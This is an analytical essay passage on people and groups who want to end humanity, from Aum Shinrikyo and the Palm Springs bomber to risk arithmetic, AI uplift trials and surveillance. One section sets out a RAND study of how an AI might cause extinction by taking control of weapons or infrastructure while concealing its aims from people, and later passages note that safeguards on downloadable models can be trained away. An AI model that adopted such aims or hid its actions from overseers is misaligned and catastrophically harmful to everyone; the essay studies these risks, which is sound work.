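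After Asahara failed to win election to the Japanese parliament, the cult turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack injured thousands and killed thirteen people according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, or twelve according to Torres.

It is unclear how Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway was supposed to lead to Armageddon. According to *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, an article by Kallenborn and Ackerman for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the cult wanted to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union had dissolved more than three years before the attack. Torres describes the attack as an attempt to set off a chain of events that would end in the apocalypse.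 It may also have had a more immediate purpose, since the cult was expecting a police raid.

Aum's weapons programmes are better evidence of what Asahara wanted, because a cult that only wanted to hold off the police would have had no use for nuclear weapons or an earthquake machine. Unlike nearly everyone else who has talked about ending the world, Aum spent years trying to acquire weapons that might have served its declared aim.

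### RISE, Kaczynski and Lee

RISE was a radical environmental group in Chicago in the early 1970s. It planned to kill humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Police arrested two of its leaders in January 1972 over a plan to contaminate the city's water supply, before the group had hurt anyone. In the terms used here, RISE wanted omnicide without extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a group with this aim needs a habitable planet, so it has reason to reject any method that would leave the Earth unable to support life.

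Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, was an American mathematician whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. He wanted to end industrial civilisation but did not want humanity to die out. In his manifesto he called for a revolution against "the economic and technological basis of the present society". He wrote that the revolution might be violent or peaceful and might take decades.

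Torres thinks that Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that brought civilisation down, but that any deaths would not have been his goal. The number of deaths would still have been enormous, because billions of people depend on industrial farming, transport and medicine. Someone can foresee those deaths and go ahead without wanting them. The collapse Kaczynski wanted would count as an existential catastrophe on the wide definition, since people might survive but never recover what they had lost.

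Another environmentalist, James Lee, came closer to opposing the human species. On 1 September 2010 he entered the Discovery Channel's building near Washington with a gun and explosives and took hostages. He wanted the channel to show programmes about improving the natural world and reversing civilisation. He also wanted people to stop having babies, whom he described as future pollution. Police snipers killed him when he aimed his gun at a hostage.

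Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised every human being. Pressing it would have ended humanity without directly killing anyone, so it would not have been omnicide. Lee's attack was an attempt to influence television, which suggests he had not given up on changing people's minds.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The Intercept (2025) reported that the embryos were unharmed because the clinic stored them elsewhere.

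An affidavit summarised in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* gives Bartkus's motive as "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it describes as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. A website and a thirty-minute recording that Bartkus left support this account. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025), which analyses this material, reports that he hoped to rid the planet of "the disease of life" and chose the clinic because it symbolised having children.

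Writers disagree about what to call Bartkus. He called himself a pro-mortalist, which he defined as someone who wants death to come sooner rather than later, preferably peacefully. Pozzoli argues that he was an efilist, because pro-mortalists oppose harming others. In *Killing for Nothing*, Baumgartner (2025) instead describes pro-mortalists as people who go beyond efilism and want sentient beings to die soon, with or without their consent.

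Pro-mortalism, as Sullivan-Bissett defines it, does not permit killing. If officials adopt the bomber's label, they may suspect people who hold that view and would never hurt anyone.

Bartkus knew that his beliefs had hardly spread beyond a few online communities, and said that he wanted "to get people's attention". He tried to livestream the bombing. His website had a list of frequently asked questions in which he answered objections and insulted opponents. He also complained at length that social media companies were censoring efilists. Kallenborn and Ackerman remark that a terrorist who killed everyone would have no one left to receive a message, unless it was meant for God or for aliens. Although Bartkus's cause was the end of all sentient life, he wanted a living audience, and his bombing was a familiar kind of terrorism, in which an attacker uses violence to publicise a cause.

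Pozzoli says nobody had previously linked efilism to ideological violence. Bartkus's case also partly fills the gap that Kallenborn and Ackerman noted in 2023, because he wanted to end life to end suffering. Ideology may not fully explain his actions, since he said he also had mental health problems.

Prosecutors alleged that Bartkus had help from Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State. They said Park shared his views, sent him large quantities of an explosive ingredient and stayed at his home for two weeks early in 2025. According to the affidavit, the two men ran experiments in the garage there, and Bartkus had researched explosives with an AI chat application shortly before Park arrived. If the allegations are true, Bartkus found a helper even though very few people share his wish, though two people are far from being a group that could threaten humanity.

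### No Lives Matter and "nihilistic violent extremism"

The FBI said Bartkus had acted with "nihilistic ideations". US authorities now use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for violence by people whom FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia describes as hostile to society and wanting to destabilise it by spreading chaos. They apply the term to online networks such as 764, whose members befriend children and then blackmail them into increasingly harmful acts. According to court documents quoted by Baumgartner, 764 aims to destroy civilised society.

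Perhaps few people in these networks want that. The FBI warns that some participants seek sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

The group with the most extreme propaganda is No Lives Matter, which Baumgartner describes as an offshoot of 764 that wants social collapse and total annihilation. Unlike the many neo-Nazi groups that want society to collapse so that they can build a racially pure one, No Lives Matter has no plan for afterwards. It has published manifestos and advice on assault and murder. Attacks associated with it have included stabbings, arson and smashing car windows. In 2025 police in the Netherlands arrested a man whom prosecutors describe as its founder. Solomon Henderson, who carried out a shooting at Antioch High School in Tennessee that January, used the group's name as a slogan in his manifesto. Baumgartner reports that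 Henderson also hoped to be admired as earlier mass killers are.

Efilism is poorly described as nihilism. Baumgartner cites the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, who explains that efilists believe in a moral duty to eliminate suffering, while nihilists deny that moral duties exist. The distinction matters for prevention because an efilist might give up a bombing that would only add to the world's suffering, while a person who enjoys destruction would not.

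The official figures need to be compared with care because they cover different sets of cases. In May 2025, ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025) reported more than 250 investigations into 764 alone. By December, the FBI was conducting more than 350 investigations into 764 and other nihilistic groups, according to NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025). In November 2026, Raia told Congress that the FBI had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism, and IANS reports that the number had risen by about 85 percent during the year.

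An 85 percent rise to 1,474 implies a starting figure of about 800, more than twice the number reported in December 2025, so the FBI was probably counting different things. All of these figures are for investigations, not attacks or convictions, and they can rise because agents look harder or adopt a new category. The FBI has set up a dedicated unit for these cases, which may explain some of the increase.

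Canada was the first country to list 764 as a terrorist entity. In the summer of 2026, investigators from nine countries took part in a European police operation that targeted thousands of websites (Beschizza, 2026, *Online nihilist networks targeted in international crackdown*). The main target was the Com, a loose collection of English-speaking online groups with no central leadership. The scale of the operation is evidence that there is a lot of violent material, but not that thousands of people want humanity to die out.

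### Declared aims and actual conduct

What these people did was much less ambitious than what they said they wanted:

| Who | Declared aim | Wanted survivors | Most serious known conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | An apocalyptic war | The faithful | Sought weapons of mass destruction and attacked Tokyo with sarin |
| RISE | Killing and replacing humanity | A few revolutionaries | Planned to contaminate a city's water |
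| Kaczynski | The end of industrial civilisation | Yes, living without industry | Killed three people with bombs |
| Lee | An end to human births | None in the long run | Took hostages |
| Bartkus | The end of all sentient life | None | Bombed a clinic |
| No Lives Matter | Social collapse and annihilation | None mentioned | Stabbings and arson |

The gap may exist because these people meant what they said but lacked the means, or because they were exaggerating. Kallenborn and Ackerman favour the first explanation for the groups they studied, whose ambition they think vastly exceeded their capability. That explanation fits Aum well, because the cult kept looking for more powerful weapons. Lee and Bartkus are harder to judge. Neither is known to have looked for a way to kill millions of people, but they may have realised that they would never find one.

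Torres tries to avoid this problem by asking what attackers would have done with a doomsday button, and concludes that Harris and Klebold would have pressed it. This is a guess, and Torres's own explanation of the massacre gives a reason to doubt it. If they wanted to take revenge on bullies and show others who was boss, killing everyone would have served them badly. Most of the victims would have been strangers who had never wronged them, and nobody would have been left to impress. A willingness to kill a few hundred people indiscriminately is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that someone would kill everyone.

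Some people may also want to end humanity without ever saying so. Bartkus's website linked to transcripts of videos that he attributed to Adam Lanza, who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Pozzoli treats this attribution as an allegation. The speaker in the videos supports the efilists, despite some disagreements, because he hates "life and value". Lanza tried to destroy evidence before the shooting and showed no interest in promoting an ideology, so if the videos are his, his extreme views about life itself nearly went unrecorded.

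### How common such wishes are

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many people want humanity to end. The closest research is on the "need for chaos", a term introduced by the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux. Their questionnaire asks people how far they agree with a series of statements, including one that society should be burned to the ground and another that they fantasise about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

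A 2018 working paper reported that 24 percent of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. About 40 percent agreed that when they thought about political and social institutions, they couldn't help thinking "just let them all burn".

None of these statements measures willingness to kill, and many people who agree with them probably don't mean it literally, so the percentages are less alarming than they look. Agreeing that institutions should burn is an easy way to express anger with politicians. The statement about a natural disaster comes closest to omnicide, but it describes a fantasy in which the respondent does nothing and some people survive.

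Even a blunter question would not give a reliable count, because surveys are bad at measuring very rare opinions. Suppose one person in 10,000 sincerely wants everyone dead, and a survey asks 10,000 people whether they do. If 2 percent of them answer carelessly or as a joke, and half of those say yes, the survey would record about 100 careless or joking yes answers and one sincere one.

The research is more useful for distinguishing between destructive wishes. In 2021, Arceneaux and colleagues analysed large representative surveys from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found signs that some high scorers want to tear society down to rebuild it, while others enjoy destruction for its own sake.

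## How hostile intent could become the power to destroy

At least a few people probably want humanity to end, but none seems to have had the means to end it. How dangerous they are depends on how much destructive power technology gives to individuals and small groups, and on how well everyone else can protect themselves.

### Attack, sabotage and unintended harm

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways in which terrorists could cause extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They could attack, either with their own weapons or by provoking states into using theirs. They could sabotage an effort to protect humanity from some other danger. An ordinary act of terrorism could also lead to catastrophe unintentionally, by leaving the world less able to deal with a larger threat.

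A small group could kill billions of people only with a technology that multiplied its efforts. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biotechnology is the only existing field that might plausibly provide one, because living things reproduce and spread by themselves. Even there, experts disagree about whether terrorists could overcome the technical obstacles. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so they would have to trick nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. That would probably work only during an international crisis, and only if political and military leaders reacted as the terrorists hoped.

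Sabotage needs much less skill than causing a catastrophe directly. Someone could kill everyone by wrecking a mission to deflect an approaching asteroid. But sabotage works only when another catastrophe is already close and there is no time for a second attempt to prevent it. In 2022 astronomers found an asteroid between 1.1 and 2.3 kilometres across, which Kallenborn and Ackerman consider large enough to destroy humanity. But the astronomers don't expect it to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, leaders could hold another a few weeks later.

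A saboteur need not want humanity to end. Radical environmentalists, for example, might attack a project to cool the planet because they thought it would damage nature. Terrorists could also contribute to a global catastrophe without intending to. In one of Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples, a biological attack kills many people, governments respond by severely restricting research, and scientists then lack the tools to stop a much worse natural pandemic.

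| Route | Wish to end humanity or civilisation | Capability | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Needed | Extraordinary | Lower than for the other routes |
| Provoked war | Needed | Great technical or political skill | High |
| Sabotage | Usually needed | Modest | Very high |
| Unintended harm | Not needed | Anything from low to high | High, especially for simple attacks |

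Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the overall likelihood of existential terrorism is extremely low, at least in the near to medium term. The acts that depend least on luck require expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with state support. The acts an ordinary group could manage would end in catastrophe only if something else were already going badly wrong. In Stone (2023), *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, Ackerman says he wouldn't lose sleep over the danger at the moment.

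This verdict applies to the present, and its authors think AI and other advances may lower the barriers considerably. They also admit that the evidence is poor, because no plot has succeeded and the failed ones may have little in common with one that would work.

### The arithmetic of many hands

Even if almost nobody wants to end humanity, the danger grows with the number of people who could. Let N be the number of people with the means, p the chance that each of them tries in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. If people act independently, the chance of at least one attempt in a year works out as it did for Torres's 500 buttons:

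1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in any given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 9.5 percent a year and about 63 percent over ten years. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1 percent a year, 1 percent over a decade and 9.5 percent over a century.

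| N | p | s | Yearly chance of an attempt | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 0.00001% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

N is probably the easiest input to estimate, since researchers can count the people who have the relevant training and equipment. Estimates of p vary widely. Kallenborn and Ackerman's "at least a handful" of people who want to exterminate humanity would be around one person in a billion, while Bostrom thinks that more than one in a million might be willing to destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves. Experience can at least set an upper limit on p. If a million people had the means for thirty years and none of them tried, p would probably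 be below one in ten million, because at any higher rate the chance of an attempt would have been at least 95 percent.

The success rate, s, is the least known of the three. There have been no successes and very few serious attempts, so the historical record is too sparse to show whether the rate is one in a hundred or one in a billion. The rate also depends on weapons that nobody has built yet. Its meaning changes with the definition of N. If everyone with a biology degree counts as having "the means", N is large and s is tiny, but if only people with a finished weapon count, N may be zero.

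The formula also assumes that each person decides independently. But a spectacular attack might inspire imitators, or lead governments to tighten security so much that nobody could try again.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

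Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make from common household materials. Governments could not remove the materials from every home, or keep the method secret for long, since scientists in other countries would discover it independently. Sooner or later, hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for extortion, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen. Nuclear bombs turned out to be difficult to make, which Bostrom regards as luck.

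Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, states cannot reliably be made to cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

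Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could survive either one, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever lets a few people cause extinction. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

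A technology can make civilisation vulnerable to hostile people by making moderate destruction extremely easy or extreme destruction moderately easy. In one of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people could kill billions after a year's work. He thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years in that case, and points out that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought weapons of mass destruction. Other vulnerabilities he describes don't require unusual values. For example, if a nuclear first strike were safe for whoever launched it, ordinary fear could be enough to start a war.

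### Is it easier to harm than to protect?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it is much easier to do great harm than great good. Almost anyone could kill several people, but few ever get the chance to save several, because that requires people to be in danger and a way to help them. A person kept healthy by years of food, shelter and care can be killed in moments. In a 2008 paper and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they conclude that improving people's education and mental abilities will put everyone at greater risk unless their morals improve too, since a few malicious people could undo the good work of everyone else.

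The same advances also help defenders. Better biology speeds up vaccine development as well as improving weapons, and better computing helps investigators as well as hackers. But defences can still fail. A defence that stops 99 percent of attacks will probably let at least one through in a hundred attempts, and Bostrom points out that some weapons may keep their advantage over defences even when technology has advanced as far as it can.

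Persson and Savulescu's argument is convincing about the power to kill millions, but much less so about the power to kill everyone, because much of the asymmetry they describe reverses when the attacker wants extinction. The attacker must then reach everyone, including people on remote islands and people who go into hiding when they hear the news, while defenders need only keep a few thousand people alive somewhere.

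Plots are also more likely to leak the more people they involve and the longer they run. If each member of a group has a 10 percent chance per year of giving the plan away, five people have a 59 percent chance of keeping it secret for one year, while twenty people have about a 0.2 percent chance of keeping it secret for three. So leaks protect well against big projects, but much less against the small teams Bostrom worries about. Authorities also don't always act on what leaks. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, pursued its weapons for years.

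An attacker must also succeed at every one of many steps. In a 2020 model of biological risks, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson treat an attack as a chain of steps and conclude that powerful actors account for most of the current risk, even though there are fewer of them. For example, in a hypothetical ten-step attack, an individual with a 50 percent chance at each step would complete all ten about once in a thousand tries. An organisation with a 90 percent chance at each step would succeed about 35 percent of the time, so it would be as dangerous as about 350 such individuals.

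### RAND's study of extinction by AI

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether AI could succeed in causing extinction, but didn't estimate how likely it was to try.

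The team considered how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world.
- A pandemic was a plausible route to extinction, but the AI would also have to kill the communities that isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.
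- Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places. An AI might make the whole planet uninhabitable with much more powerful greenhouse gases, but only if it could organise their production on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about but not impossible. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while concealing what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

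A human group would also have to meet most of these conditions, and would find the last especially hard. After causing a collapse, its members would have to hunt for survivors without the food, medicine and electricity they had depended on.

The condition about intent seems too strict, because an AI with indifferent values could cause extinction as a side effect of its projects. Vermeer says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of those scenarios, but a foreseen side effect is not an accident. An AI that had already taken control of the world would also have much more time than the study's scenarios suggest. It could kill the isolated communities over decades, with no one left to organise resistance.

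The study's most useful finding about human attackers is how much harder it would be to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone. Its finding about AI depends on the tools the team considered, and a much more intelligent system might find others.

### Does AI help untrained people cause mass harm?

AI could also increase the danger by helping people who already have hostile values. Researchers call this help "uplift" and usually measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Knowledge tests gave them good reason to worry. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

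*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers turned off, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) without AI.

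AI users did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only nine people finished, so the trial couldn't rule out that AI had doubled the chance of completing the work, though it is stronger evidence against a very large effect. The volunteers also had a fully equipped laboratory, which many attackers would not have.

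The models in the trial are now more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines what participants asked the AI and what it told them. The models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding participants back. The paper also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore less reassuring now, because better models have removed part of the barrier it measured.

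AI already helped novices a lot on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Someone who can answer such questions still has to do the physical work, and the remaining obstacles matter more as the intellectual ones shrink.

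The most recent trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), tested whether the company's new model, Beam, gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning a biological attack. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. But the sample was small, with one significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

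Trained people may be a greater concern than novices, because they can spot an AI's mistakes and already know how to work in a laboratory. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

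Even if AI greatly improved novices' laboratory skill, the risk might not rise in proportion. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. Their estimate is an informed judgement, with no record of such outbreaks to check it against, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

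AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate classifiers to block harmful conversations. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations voluntarily, and Gounder warns that no law requires companies to do this. Such safeguards are much weaker for models that people can download, because users can retrain them to remove the refusals.

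### Limits on access and stronger defences

Restricting access to dangerous materials, equipment and information lowers N, the number of people with the means. Bostrom suggests requiring background checks in some laboratories, licensing amateur biology, and having a few closely monitored companies provide sensitive services so that fewer people own the equipment. These measures work best soon after an invention, when only specialists can use it. They do little once the knowledge is public and the materials are widely available.

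Stronger defences lower s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Vermeer recommends better monitoring for pandemics, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases. Kallenborn and Ackerman want backups for any protective measure that would be disastrous to lose, for example by having asteroid-deflection programmes in several countries. These defences don't require anyone to identify the attackers in advance, and many also protect against accidents and natural disasters. The uncertainty about p matters less if s is very low. Defence is therefore the most attractive remedy where it is technically possible, but there may be no good defence against some weapons.

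Defences can also work in layers. If three layers each stop 90 percent of attempts, and they fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all of them. But if the layers share a weakness, close to one in ten could get through.

### Moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu propose to lower p by making people more altruistic and fair-minded. They support traditional moral education but doubt that it will be enough, so they also want research into drugs and other biomedical treatments. No existing treatment can do this reliably.

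Bostrom is sceptical that changing people's preferences would help much against the easiest weapons of mass destruction. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. To see why, suppose that 100,000 people are willing to use a weapon, and that devastating civilisation could take anywhere from 1 to 100,000 attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. If half of these people change their minds, civilisation is safe only if it takes more than 50,000 attackers to devastate it. The chance of that is log₁₀(2) ÷ 5, or about 6 percent.

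In the many-hands calculation, by contrast, halving p from one in ten million cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe almost exactly in half, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. The results differ because the expected number of successful attacks is different in each calculation. When success is rare, every would-be attacker who changes their mind reduces the danger, but persuading half of them hardly matters when there are far more than a catastrophe requires. Moral enhancement is therefore more promising against weapons that are difficult to use than against the easy ones that worry Bostrom most.

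Moral enhancement would also have to reach people who don't want it. Persson and Savulescu have argued that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory, like education, because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer. The philosopher John Harris objects that such treatments could take away the freedom to do wrong, which gives good conduct its value. Persson and Savulescu reply that naturally kind people are no less free than others. That reply is reasonable for someone who chooses the treatment, but it doesn't show that a government may force the treatment on everyone or would choose the right values.

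### Surveillance and its dangers

Bostrom argues that if a weapon were easy enough to make, only extremely effective policing could protect civilisation from it. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of global economic output.

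Watching what people do is more practical than predicting who is dangerous. Suppose 800 people in a world of 8 billion are plotting mass murder, and a test detects 99 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 80 million innocent people, or roughly 100,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of several cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even by that standard, the test would flag a thousand times too many innocent people.

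If a single success would be catastrophic, surveillance has to catch almost every attempt, so no country could stay out of the system. Bostrom adds that effective global governance might be needed to make reluctant states take part. He acknowledges that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone replace it. He deliberately leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

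Terrorists might bring about such a regime without meaning to. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a scenario in which a government introduces total surveillance after a major attack, sincerely wanting to protect people, and authoritarians later take over the system. A would-be dictator could also use an attack as a pretext, as the Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933.

Suppose that universal surveillance removed a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction but created a 0.2 percent yearly risk that a tyrant would seize the system and keep it for ever. Over a century, this would replace a 9.5 percent risk of extinction with an 18 percent risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who considered extinction far worse might still accept that. These figures are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real ones, which is a strong reason to try less drastic measures first.

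Bostrom replies that waiting could be fatal. A dangerous discovery might give the world only days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused until an emergency. That would protect some privacy in the meantime, but a hostile ruler who came to power would only have to switch it on.

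## Rulers and fanatics served by obedient AI

A tyrant who took over a worldwide surveillance system would still need people to run it and arrest the suspects it flagged, and some of those people might refuse. Machines doing the same work might not refuse, because an intent-aligned AI would serve a murderous ruler as faithfully as a kind one.

Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the danger from misaligned AI but can increase the danger from the people who control the AI. Anyone who controls an AI's training can also leave out the refusals that companies build into current chatbots.

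Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, describes how someone who values death, punishment or destruction for its own sake might come to control an extremely capable AI. They could run the laboratory that builds it, having stolen the key ideas or won the race fairly. They could also take over another laboratory's system as a trusted employee, a politician with power over the company, or a hacker. Someone with milder malice might make a benevolent system pursue the opposite of what its makers wanted. Buhler doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

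### Malevolent personalities

Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), argue that some personalities are especially dangerous in positions of power. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a hunger for admiration
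- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's pain

Most people have these traits to some degree, and those who score high on one tend to score high on the others. Psychologists usually measure them by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. *What is malevolence?*, a later review, reports answers from more than 37,000 people. About 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to go to hell with them, and about 21 percent agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two.

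Such questionnaires are of little use for screening leaders, because a clever candidate can lie. Clinical diagnoses don't help much either, because doctors mostly diagnose people who are struggling or have committed crimes. Althaus and Baumann worry more about callous people with good self-control, who have no reason to see a therapist and rarely get caught. They would like a test that nobody can fake, perhaps based on brain scans, but none exists yet. They acknowledge that a government could misuse such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

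Malevolent people are probably more common among those in power than in the general population, because they tend to want power more than others do and have fewer scruples about how they get it. Narcissists also often make a good first impression, and ruthlessness is an advantage in times of upheaval. *What is malevolence?* cites a meta-analysis in which about 4.5 percent of adults counted as psychopaths, compared with 12.9 percent in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives. In another study, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a 1-to-5 scale of dark traits.

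These figures come from self-reports, and students don't represent the public well. The 4.5 percent figure falls to 1.2 percent with a checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour. Dark traits can also hold people back, since psychopaths are more likely to end up in prison or homeless. Some over-representation seems likely, but nobody knows how much.

The main historical evidence is Hitler, Stalin and Mao, whom Althaus and Baumann describe as extremely narcissistic and sadistic. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. These cases show that such people can win absolute power. It is harder to establish whether their personalities caused the atrocities. A country in chaos is more likely both to fall to a ruthless leader and to suffer mass violence, and power may make people crueller. Althaus and Baumann also admit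 that historians may notice dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good.

Their best evidence that personality matters is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. However, both men also inherited a more secure state than Stalin had. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short assessment by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that the danger has historical precedent but says its size relative to other problems is unclear.

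### Ideological fanaticism

Many people have taken part in atrocities because they believed they were doing right. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic by three traits: complete certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The most dangerous fanatics have all three, since a Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind, and someone who hates but rejects violence does less damage. Martin Luther King had strong convictions but wasn't a fanatic, because he sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

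Hitler was both malevolent and a fanatic, but many people are only one or the other. Malevolent people generally look after their own interests, so threats may deter them, but some fanatics are willing to die for their cause.

The essay attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to fanaticism, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. In each of the eight, fanaticism was, in the writers' judgement, one of the few most important causes. The other two are the First World War and King Leopold's rule of the Congo. The essay ranks events by estimated deaths and includes only intentional mass killing, not accidental famines or pandemics, on the grounds that intentional killing best reveals people's final values. The top ten account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in the 116 atrocities that killed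 more than 100,000 people each.

The result depends partly on how the essay groups and dates events. For instance, it splits the Second World War into three entries. Merging them would free two of the ten places, and fanaticism would then account for six to eight of the ten, depending on which events were added. Starting in 1800 also leaves out most deaths from the Atlantic slave trade, which the essay puts at more than 15 million and which greed explains better than fanaticism.

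A more serious problem is that the definition of fanaticism includes willingness to use brutal violence. Anyone who organises a massacre automatically meets that condition, so the count is partly circular as evidence that fanaticism is linked to atrocity. It isn't entirely circular, because Leopold's regime was extremely violent and still doesn't count as fanatical.

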